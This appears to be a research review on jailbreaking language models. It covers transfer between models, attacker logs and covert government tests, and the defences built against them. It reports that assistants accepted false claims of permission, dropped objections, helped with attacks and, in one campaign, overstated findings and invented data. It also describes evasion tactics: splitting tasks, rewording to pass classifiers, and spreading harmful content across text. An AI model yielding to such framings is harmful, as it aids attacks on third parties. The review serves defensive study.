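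Another possible reason is that a suffix leaves the plain request in place, and some very small models may answer that request even without the suffix, but a long, elaborate framing may confuse them. The transfer rate is not corrected for requests that the small model would have answered anyway, so it counts those answers as transfer.

Neither study tests the framings that people write and share. PAIR and AutoDAN adjust their wording to a particular model, so their prompts may transfer less well than a hand-written story or false purpose. People are also more likely to pass on a hand-written jailbreak that works on several models, so the popular ones are more likely to transfer. Angell and colleagues included both suffixes and hand-written framings, but their main results pool all the strategies.

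A fair comparison would take framings and suffixes that work equally well on the same source model, send both to the same target models along with the plain requests, and score the answers for usefulness. It is reasonable to expect readable framings to transfer more evenly between capable chat models, but without such a test, the evidence does not show that they transfer better in general.

### Transfer between large and small models

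*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* created jailbreaks on three models with about 14 billion to 72 billion parameters and tried them on six models with 125 million to 1 billion. Transfer rates depended heavily on the combination of source and target model. Prompts about violence from two of the large models often had transfer rates of 0.70 to 0.90 on the two most susceptible small models, while the rates for similar prompts from the third were often below 0.20 on the same targets. Prompts about hacking and violence generally transferred better than those about fraud or illegal drugs.

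The paper uses this transfer for defence. Before a large model receives a prompt, a small one drafts several answers and a filter checks them. Harmless prompts almost never led to unsafe drafts, so even a few unsafe drafts are a warning. Compared with a filter that checked only the prompt, one version of this system reduced missed attacks by an average of 57% for GCG but only 7.74% for AutoDAN. Because the defence relies on transfer, it is weaker against jailbreaks that transfer poorly.

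Attackers are usually more interested in transfer from small models to large ones, because small models take less compute to run and the most capable models are large. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) reports that attacks chosen on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model succeeded about 82% of the time on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. It also reports some transfer between different companies' models.

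Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, reports results less favourable to the attacker. Pal sent 400 harmful requests to each of 12 models, first in plain words and then inside published jailbreaks. The study doesn't follow individual prompts from one model to another, but it compares the same jailbreaks on models of very different sizes. The last column of the table uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

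| Model | Parameters | Plain request | With a jailbreak | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18.1 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 10.9 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 7.9 times |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 6.8 times |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 10.9 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% | 7.4 times |

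The jailbreaks raised the odds of a harmful answer by 5.7 to 18.1 times across the 12 models, so they affect models of different sizes. But the larger Qwen models started from a lower rate and remained much safer. All models received the same prompts, so at most 18% of those that worked on the smallest Qwen model could also have worked on the largest (12.6 divided by 70.8). Success on a very small model is therefore usually weak evidence that a prompt will work on a large one. An attacker can do better by taking only the strongest prompts from the small model, which may help to explain the 82% on Gemma.

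The models differed in more than size. Pal ran the small ones locally in compressed form and used most of the large ones through online services, with different settings for generating answers. Phi-3.5-mini was also safer than Mixtral, which is over ten times as large. The judge's mistakes may account for much of the 1.8% rate for plain requests, which would make the true increase in odds for the safest models uncertain.

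### Explanations of transfer

One explanation of transfer is that models represent text in similar ways, so an input that exploits a flaw in one model's representations also exploits it in another's. Another is that developers use similar safety data, which leaves the same gaps in their models. A third is that models can all understand language, so a story or false purpose that makes sense to one also makes sense to the others.

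*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of the role of safety data. Chang and colleagues started with models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 collections of text, with three training runs per collection. The runs on the same text differed only in the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the data. They then gave two copies of each model the same further training, including the same safety data, but with the examples in a different order for each copy. This produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each.

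Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every prompt, the researchers calculated how often the model did not refuse, then measured how closely these rates matched between two models. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate, they corrected each correlation *r* for sampling noise:

corrected correlation = *r* / √(*ρ*ₐ × *ρ*ᵦ)

Here *ρ*ₐ and *ρ*ᵦ measure how consistent each model's own rates are from one half of its answers to the other.

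| What the two models share, besides safety data | Corrected correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model | Effect of the strongest tenth of prompts on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| The same pretraining text, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Different pretraining text and runs | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

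A jailbreak counts as reliable if the model fails to refuse it at least 90% of the time. The last column compares how often each model failed to refuse the prompts that worked best on the first model.

Models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, but those from different runs differed noticeably, even with identical pretraining text and safety data. Gaps in the safety data therefore can't be the whole explanation, because all these models would then be vulnerable to nearly the same prompts. When Chang and colleagues used other safety data for one of the 25 collections, the difference between the first two correlations was 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the same models with the original data. The details of a model's vulnerability therefore depend on something that develops during pretraining, as the theory of shared representations predicts.

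The strongest prompts still kept about 92% of their effect on models with different pretraining text. All three explanations fit this result, since the models shared their safety data and had similar designs and abilities. Chang and colleagues also point out that all their models tended to refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks. When they removed the average effects of each jailbreak template and each request from one group of prompts, the gap between models from the same run and those from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. This suggests that models from different runs are similar mainly in which templates and which requests work on them, and much less similar in which combinations of the two work.

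The same one of 91 templates was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. Someone who ranks attacks on a single model may therefore be measuring accidents of its training. However, the study counted non-refusals rather than useful answers, and its judge missed many refusals. The judge put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but a check against human labels lowered it to 27.8%. A smaller test with human labels also found that models from the same run agreed more closely.

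Safety training strongly affects whether a framing works, as mismatched generalization predicts and as Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed for requests written in the past tense. A framing may transfer among many models whose developers have overlooked it, then stop working on one of them after an update.

Shared language ability helps explain why some dissimilar models are vulnerable to the same prompts, but not why capable models from different companies responded so differently to the same poems, or why strings with no ordinary meaning sometimes transfer between models.

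Shared representations have the most direct experimental support, from the imitation test by Angell and colleagues. But a model that learns to imitate another's answers may gain both similar representations and similar abilities, so the two are hard to separate. Comparing copies of one pretrained model trained on different safety data would show how much those data contribute. Chang and colleagues changed the safety data for both models in each pair, so the gap they reported does not measure that contribution.

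Using the similarity measure to predict transfer to a closed model requires white-box access to that model, because the measure is calculated from the activations of both models. An attacker without this access can still try the prompt on the closed model.

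## Deceptive framing in real use and in covert government tests

People who misuse closed models often use much simpler framings than researchers test. The evidence comes from prompt logs that attackers left exposed, an AI company's investigation of its own users, a covert US government test, and collections of jailbreaks written by the public.

### Claims of permission in attackers' logs

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex keep a record of prompts on the user's machine. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of such records from attackers' machines. This analysis is separate from Cisco's test of multi-turn attacks. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had exposed the records online by mistake and mostly used closed models.

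Talos found that many attackers claimed to own the equipment they were attacking, and the model often accepted this without proof. Others said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. One user repeatedly described the work as a competition, although the targets seemed to be live commercial services. Over two long sessions, the assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions for this user and found private video recordings that could be opened without an account.

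Some attackers left their purpose out of their requests and split a project across several sessions and files, so that no single request looked dangerous. One group built a system that divided each attack among more than a dozen AI agents. It gave each agent a narrow task, described in neutral words, and did not tell it the overall aim. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected, and the group broke into a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia.

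Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support people who do security work for a living.

Talos itself could not always tell which users were legitimate. One user listed exactly which systems a company had authorized for testing and appeared to be a legitimate researcher. Another kept proper test records and had a report from a security company, but also tried passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that the server did not belong to the target. Some of the claims that models accepted may therefore have been true.

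### When models objected

Talos concludes that guardrails, including a model's own refusals, accomplished little when they did engage. The individual cases suggest several reasons for this.

In one case, the model objected too late. A user with little programming skill asked for a tool that floods online services with traffic, supposedly to test the protection of a home network. The model asked some questions and then supplied a basic tool. The clearest evidence of misuse appeared only afterward, when large numbers of devices connected to the tool and the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 television devices. The model then began to object, and it kept objecting when the user insisted that the devices were only simulated.

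In another case, a user wanted to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model warned that some of the people on the lists had never signed up, and called the plan close to phishing. The user then claimed that the addresses belonged to former customers. The model accepted this claim, which it couldn't verify, and dropped its objection. The names of the lists pointed to other companies, which was evidence against the claim, but the model suggested an innocent explanation that the user had not offered.

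Other models asked for proof. When one user wanted to test a company's systems, the model asked for a link to the bug bounty scheme or a written agreement. It agreed to confirm certain flaws without changing anything, but refused to alter a live system even for a bug bounty. That limit applies whether or not the user is honest, much like OpenAI's approach of judging the answer instead of the asker. But the models did not apply such limits consistently. Sometimes a user only had to repeat that the work was for a bug bounty to get past them. In another set of logs, the model refused to run a known attack on a live website without written authorization, but in other conversations it accepted a short claim of ownership and helped with password attacks.

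One attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept refusing, then gave up on deception and switched to an "uncensored" model, which complied. The resulting agent exploited flaws in real applications and copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users.

Talos does not name the uncensored model. Such models are typically open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse. A closed model's refusal can still delay an attacker and may force them to use a less capable model. Refusals give more protection the further the best uncensored models lag behind the closed ones. In this case, the uncensored model was good enough.

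### The 2025 espionage campaign

Well-resourced attackers have also used false claims of authority. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

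The operators used Claude Code as an agent, and Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. To get the model's help, they claimed to work for legitimate security companies and said it was taking part in defensive testing. Their software also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

This worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Monitoring can detect a pattern like this even when each request looks acceptable. Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating the campaign, banning accounts and notifying the affected organizations.

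Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. These errors resemble the jailbreak tax, the loss of accuracy that some jailbreaks cause. But Anthropic did not compare the results with the same work done for an honest client, so the errors may have had nothing to do with the deception.

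The account comes from Anthropic, whose product the group misused, and Anthropic can see only how people use Claude. It believes that other leading models would behave similarly, but this case provides no direct evidence of that. Anthropic also doesn't report how many times Claude refused before the operators persuaded it.

### Why these cases give no success rate

To calculate how often a false claim works, researchers need to count failed attempts as well as successful ones. Talos does not report the total number of requests or refusals in its logs. Even if it did, the logs would not be a random sample, because people who fail and give up probably leave less for researchers to find.

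Suppose 1,000 people try a false claim, and it works for 100 of them. Those 100 go on to build servers and tools, and researchers find logs from 10% of them. The other 900 give up, and researchers find logs from only 1% of them. The researchers then have logs from 10 people who succeeded and 9 who failed, which suggests a success rate of about 53%, although the true rate is 10%.

The logs also come from people careless enough to expose them. More careful attackers may use better methods or run open-weight models on their own machines. The espionage campaign shows that skilled groups can rely on simple claims too, but we can't tell from one campaign how common this is.

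It is also unclear how much harm the models added, because nobody knows what the attackers would have done without them. Talos found that novices could build tools that worked to some extent but struggled to improve them, while experts achieved far more. Some attempts failed even though the model cooperated fully. In one, it helped try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. The espionage group relied mostly on standard open-source tools, so Anthropic attributes the advance to how the group combined them, not to new techniques.

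Some cases of clear harm provide little evidence of how the attacker deceived the model, or whether they did. One French-speaking attacker used an AI-assisted system to collect data from 54 targets, but Talos recovered only the instructions and tools, and no conversations, so we can't tell whether the model ever objected or what the attacker said to persuade it.

### The US government's covert tests

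The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, ran its own test in spring 2026 for a study that Senator Maggie Hassan had requested. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) is dated October 16, and GAO released it on November 18.

After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty attack and an attack on the electricity grid. It identified the four most-used AI platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. It gave each platform a random letter and reported the results only by letter.

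GAO then prompted each platform for a plan and checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who also advised on which parts it could safely check. One expert was a bomb squad commander from a large city's fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO's checks are a much better test of whether the information was usable than most laboratory studies, which rely on a language model to judge the answers.

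All four platforms produced information that GAO judged viable for an attack, each in less than 12 hours. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Safeguards on every platform responded by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them each time.

The published summary says only that the investigators used common techniques for bypassing safeguards, so it is unclear how much of their success came from deceptive framing.

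ABC News reports that GAO ran the experiment only once on each platform. One success is weak evidence of how often a platform would produce a plan, but the four together are more informative. If the tests were independent and each platform had the same chance *p* of producing a plan, the chance of four successes would be *p*⁴, which is only about 5% when *p* = 47%. The average chance across the platforms for a similar user was therefore probably at least about one half, though the platforms may have differed widely.

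The results do not show which platform is safest, because the platforms are anonymous and each was tested on only one scenario. Any difference between two platforms could therefore come from the subject of the prompts.

GAO's results are consistent with Timm and colleagues' failure to find a universal jailbreak for two leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. GAO's investigators needed only one plan from each platform, rather than a method that works on many requests, and they had hours to adjust their approach. The two tests may also have used different versions of the models.

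GAO says that the information was not new, but that the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. If so, the platforms would mainly save an attacker time and effort. To measure how much, researchers would need to give the same planning task to people with and without AI. Experts can judge whether a plan is viable, but that doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

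Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (which makes Grok) told GAO that they continually test their systems and use several layers of protection. According to ABC News, all four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the test. GAO gave the companies its findings on request but kept some details out of the public report to prevent misuse. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, acknowledged the companies' assurances but called misuse of the technology "a growing risk to our nation". GAO tested the platforms as they were in spring 2026 and would have to repeat the test to show whether the changes worked.

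### Jailbreaks from the public

Collections of prompts from ordinary users are much larger than those of attackers' logs, but most are several years old. Shen and colleagues collected jailbreaks in 2022 and 2023. Twenty-eight accounts kept revising their jailbreaks for more than 100 days and produced nine each on average. Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord, but from September, more than three quarters came from websites where people share prompts of all kinds.

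About 9% of the prompts in the collection were jailbreaks. This figure doesn't measure how common jailbreaking was among users, because the researchers deliberately included communities devoted to it. A shared prompt is also not evidence of harm, since people may post or try one out of curiosity.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) instead studied conversations in which nobody had asked the users to break the system. The researchers took requests from conversations that a moderation filter had flagged in two large public collections of chats. They kept the roughly 16,850 that got harmful answers from a model with only light safety training. GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of tactics in these requests, and the researchers sorted those uses into 5,688 groups.

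The users' requests contained 6.3 tactics on average, compared with 3.9 to 4.7 for three automated laboratory methods. The researchers had filtered out simple requests, and GPT-4 counted small touches such as a joke or a content warning as tactics, so the average doesn't show that the typical user wrote elaborate jailbreaks. The researchers also found far more groups of tactics in the users' requests than in the laboratory ones, but they had about 40 times as many user requests to search.

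*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) came to a different view of users' methods. The study gathered about 2.2 million conversations, including the two collections that *WILDTEAMING at Scale* used and others from hacking events. In a sample of 103,981 conversations, it compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, variety of words and how predictable the text was.

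They expressed each difference as

*δ* = (chance that the jailbreak scores higher) − (chance that it scores lower)

where the comparison is between a randomly chosen message from each group. A value of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. The largest difference between jailbreaks and ordinary conversations was in length, at 0.20, so a user's message in a successful jailbreak would be longer than an ordinary one about 60% of the time, ignoring ties. Nearly all the other differences were negligible.

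The two studies measured different things, so both can be right. A request may contain six simple tricks and still use ordinary language. But the study by Creo and colleagues has a serious weakness as evidence about deceptive framing, because it identified jailbreaks by toxicity rather than intent. It counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic score rated both the user's and the model's text as toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's text was toxic.

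By this definition, about 5% of the conversations were jailbreak attempts, and a third of those succeeded. These figures don't supply the missing rates of use and success for deceptive framing, because someone who politely gives a false reason for a dangerous request counts as an ordinary user, and someone who merely insults a chatbot counts as attempting a jailbreak. Most of the attackers in the Talos logs would probably have been classified as ordinary users.

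### Simple claims and elaborate methods

In the cases Talos found, people mostly just said they had permission. Laboratory researchers give elaborate methods far more attention than their use in these cases justifies.

In Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's experiment, false purposes mostly got partial answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whereas attackers in the logs often got working tools. Failures missing from the logs may explain part of this difference. The requests also differed, because benchmark requests are usually meant to be clearly harmful, while checking a server for flaws is ordinary professional work, and a little reassurance is enough for a model to treat it that way. Attackers could also continue for many sessions and fix whatever did not work, while the experiment judged individual answers.

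A benchmark that sends one complete harmful request at a time will miss an attack split into requests that each look acceptable. A more realistic test would measure whether a user can finish a harmful project over many sessions. It would also have to include honest users with similar projects, since a model could otherwise pass by refusing all security work.

Elaborate methods may still matter for subjects where a simple claim fails. Attackers have little reason to use them while simple claims work, so their absence from the logs does not show that they would be useless. Creo and colleagues warn that researchers who publish such methods could give ordinary users more sophisticated jailbreaks than those users would invent themselves.

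## Tests against defended systems

Many of the success rates reported so far come from tests on models without the filters used in finished products. Defences can reduce those rates to a few percent, but crude ones also stop the model from answering harmless questions. British government experts still found a way past every system they examined in their first two years of testing.

### How each defence deals with framing

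Developers can check the request, the answer, the model's internal activity or the user's identity. They can also train the model to refuse more reliably.

| Defence | How it deals with a deceptive framing | White-box access needed? |
|---|---|---|
| **Input classifier** | Looks for a harmful request behind the wording, but reads the same misleading text as the model | No |
| **Output classifier** | Checks the answer, which a framing usually changes less than the request | No |
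| **Restating the request** | Replaces the framed request with a plainer one and judges that | No |
| **Training on reframed examples** | Teaches the model to refuse more versions of a request | Usually, to change the weights |
| **Reasoning about policy** | Has the model compare the request with written rules before it answers | Only if the developer trains the model to do it |
| **Internal probe** | Looks for signs of harm in the model's activations | Yes |
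| **Identity check** | Uses evidence about the user instead of the user's own claims | No |

The developer of a closed model can use white-box defences that outside attackers cannot inspect. With an open-weight model, attackers have the same access as the developer and can remove these defences.

Deceptive framing that works on a model can also work on the input classifier protecting it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. The testers found that certain false statements, such as a claim about earlier checks, could get harmful content past an early classifier. Anthropic has since fixed this weakness. It is harder to get past an output classifier by framing alone, because dangerous instructions look much the same whether the user asked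 for them openly or as part of a story. Safe-completion training also focuses on the safety of the output.

Training on reframed examples works against the framings it covers, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed for the past tense. But Wei and colleagues found that resistance to role-play did little to stop other attacks, so the examples have to be varied.

OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment trains a model to reason about the company's safety policy before it answers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists it among several measures that preceded large improvements in some systems, but does not measure its effect separately. Persuasion still worked on the reasoning models in the second Wharton experiment, so reasoning is not a complete defence.

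### What simple defences cost

Hong and colleagues added nine defences to the models in their comparison and repeated the attacks. To measure the cost to ordinary users, they also gave the defended models 100 harmless multiple-choice questions from two standard tests. Without a defence, the hosted models answered 89.2% of these correctly. Five of the defences work from outside the model, so the researchers could use them on the hosted models:

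| Defence | Attack success, without → with | Accuracy on harmless questions, in points | Refusals of harmless questions, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 26.5% → 2.7% | −60.6 | +68.0 |
| Reconstructing the request | 26.5% → 4.6% | −78.5 | +5.3 |
| Input filter | 26.6% → 9.9% | −69.0 | +15.0 |
| Comparing answers to altered copies (JailGuard) | 26.6% → 16.5% | −18.2 | +20.0 |
| Randomly altering the request (SmoothLLM) | 26.5% → 22.8% | −2.8 | 0.0 |

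The output filter stopped about nine tenths of the successful attacks, but accuracy fell to about 29%. The filter checks whether an answer looks like a refusal, then searches for phrases on a fixed list and replaces any answer that contains one. It ignores meaning, so it treats a history lesson and a set of instructions the same way if both contain a listed phrase. The input filter also relies on word lists. The results for these two filters are a reason to avoid word matching, but they don't show that all filtering reduces accuracy this much.

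Restating a request in plain words should work well against deceptive framing, because it removes the story or false purpose. The version Hong and colleagues tested reconstructs the request from the model's own answer. It greatly reduced attack success, but accuracy on harmless questions fell to about 11%, worse than guessing on a four-option question. Refusals rose only slightly, so the drop came mainly from worse answers. A short answer to a multiple-choice question may contain too little information to reconstruct the question, but scores on two sets of open-ended tasks also fell by more than 50 points.

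SmoothLLM reduced accuracy for users only slightly but prevented few attacks. One likely reason is that its small random changes to a prompt can break a computed suffix, which depends on exact characters, but don't change the meaning of a story or a false purpose.

Hong and colleagues' implementations of the other four defences needed white-box access, so they tested these only on the local models. PrimeGuard, which assesses the intent and risk of a request before deciding how to handle it, gave the study's best balance between blocking attacks and preserving task performance. It cut attack success from 37.9% to 6.9%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by only 4 points, but scores on the open-ended tasks fell by 10 to 12 points. PrimeGuard worked especially well against GPTFuzzer, the most successful readable framing, lowering its success rate by 80.8 points.

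A defence that uses the model's gradients to detect attacks lowered their success rate by only 1.3 points, and one that rejects improbable answers lowered it by 2.7. White-box access alone helps defenders little, as it does attackers.

The fourth white-box defence, which adds a computed safety instruction to the prompt, raised attack success from 37.9% to 41.2%. It helped against GPTFuzzer but made four other attacks, including persuasion, more successful by 15 to 26 points. Even for plain requests with no attack, 19.5% went from a safe answer to a harmful one, which Hong and colleagues call backfire. A different judge found that the defence helped slightly, so its average effect is uncertain, but a developer can't assume that adding a safety instruction makes a model safer.

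### Classifiers that learn from reworded examples

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a much more capable filter. They began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model used it to write harmful and harmless examples, which the researchers paraphrased, translated and combined with known jailbreak techniques. They trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. The answer classifier updates its estimate of harm with each new token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

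This method trains the guardrail, instead of the model, on reframed examples. Adding more kinds of rewording generally improved the classifiers, as one would expect from mismatched generalization.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. To succeed, they had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted described an attack that met this standard on all ten questions.

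However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so no company could have used it in a product.

The participants often got past the prototype by rewording a question until it looked harmless. Sharma and colleagues sent a random sample of these prompts to models with different levels of protection. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, a safety-trained model to about 14%, and a safety-trained model with both classifiers to 0.5%. Even the model with no safety training had a low rate, probably because participants had changed the questions so much that they no longer asked for the harmful information.

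The team then built a version that needed less computing power and had a longer list of permitted content, and tested it on chemical weapons. The test used 5,681 automatically generated attacks, reworded in ways absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and under 5% of the time with them. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

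These results are far better than the phrase filter's, but the tests differed. The 2025 classifiers cover a few dangerous subjects, while Hong and colleagues' requests cover many kinds of harm.

### The 2026 version

Later testing found serious weaknesses in this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports four universal jailbreaks against a last-generation system, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. Some attacks spread the harmful content across a longer text. Others made the answer look harmless to a classifier that could not see the request.

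The same kinds of attack also made the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions right, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The jailbreak tax, the share of its normal accuracy that it lost, was therefore 56% and 34%. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less, and Zhu and colleagues have since found much smaller losses in stronger models.

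Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. To save computing power, they had a classifier that needs little compute screen all traffic and pass only suspicious conversations to one that needs more. Finally, they replaced the first of these two classifiers with a probe, a simple calculation on activations that the protected model already produces.

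The probe needs white-box access and uses the kind of internal harm signal that Zhao and colleagues found. It tended to make different mistakes from the external classifiers, so combining the two caught more attacks than either did alone. The final system screens every conversation with the probe and sends about 5.5% of them to a second classifier.

Testers tried to get the model to answer eight weapons-related questions. In the table, an attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

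| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Computing cost, relative to the last generation | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings in computing power are large and clear. Refusals fell only from 0.073%, the rate for the last-generation system in the same study, to 0.050%. The paper's summary compares the final rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but that figure was for an older set of classifiers.

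It is less certain that the final system is harder to break. At the previous generation's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities. If discoveries were independent, chance would give one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed during the study. Testers in the programme found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. They found none for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

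### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

That difference between the programme's testers and the outside experts is an example of a general problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that defences tested on fixed attacks look stronger than they are. A developer who publishes a defence has already committed to a design, so an attacker can study how it behaves and tailor an attack to it. This is called an adaptive attack.

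Suppose a defence blocks 99 of 100 known framings. If a test uses each framing once, the measured attack success rate is 1%. An attacker who can find the hundredth framing and reuse it may succeed almost every time, so the 1% rate does not measure how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

The experiments in this section differ in how far they let attackers adapt to the defence. Sharma and colleagues' figure of under 5% comes from a fixed collection of attacks, although some were designed with classifiers in mind. Hong and colleagues used attacks that adjust to the defended system's replies, but did not redesign them for each defence. Anthropic's programmes were a harder test because participants could change their approach whenever the system blocked them.

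Cost can be a more useful measure than a success rate because it accounts for the attacker's search for an attack that works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which summarizes the tests by Timm and colleagues, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with the researchers' automatic tool, defined as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. For Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 for an attack that worked in every area tested and $24 for one that covered cyberattacks alone. The tool found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

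The tool recombines known techniques, so the estimates apply to an attacker who puts in little effort. According to the same summary, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models.

### Expert tests by the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI uses experts to look for new attacks. It calls a jailbreak universal if the jailbreak reliably gets a model to answer a range of forbidden requests, with answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, UK AISI says it found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

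The time needed to break some systems rose sharply. The institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. For the older system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The newer one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The final attacks worked about equally well, so the stronger safeguards delayed the expert but did not reduce what the expert eventually obtained.

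This comparison covers two selected systems and is not an industry average. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems. UK AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (*R*² = 0.097).

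Protection also varied by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's attack team, said a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have built extra classifiers for biology, which don't block requests about other subjects. Subjects with few harmless uses may also be easier to block. The institute sometimes got harmful answers without a jailbreak.

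According to Davies, open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Anyone who downloads the weights can cheaply train away the model's refusals and run it without any separate filter, and the developer cannot repair copies already in circulation. This comparison includes attacks that change the model, which the studies of prompts leave out, so it better indicates how much white-box access can help. But it does not isolate the effect of access, because it compares different systems.

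More recent results suggest that experts can still break well-defended systems. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

### What deeper access gives official testers

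The institute's experts often knew much more about the safeguards than an ordinary attacker would. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company supported tests of its biological safeguards by providing unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, internal policies and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off the system that bans accounts. Anthropic gave testers unprotected models, design documents and the scores that its classifiers assigned to each attempt.

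The testers had mostly grey-box access. They could see details of the safeguards, but neither company says it gave them the model's weights. The scores are particularly useful because they show whether a blocked attempt came close to succeeding. With an unprotected model, testers can first find out what a harmful answer would contain, then work on one layer of protection at a time.

Both companies say this access made the tests more effective. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and one jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. UK AISI also reports in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that the access helped its tests. But these are the collaborators' own accounts, not experiments, and they don't include how long the same people would have taken without the extra access.

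Without the extra access, an ordinary attacker would probably need longer than the institute's published times and would also have to avoid being banned. By the end of OpenAI's tests, finding a universal jailbreak set off many warnings, which the company says would normally lead to a ban. A defence that occasionally fails can therefore still stop an attacker who needs thousands of attempts, if the company notices the pattern and the attacker cannot easily open new accounts.

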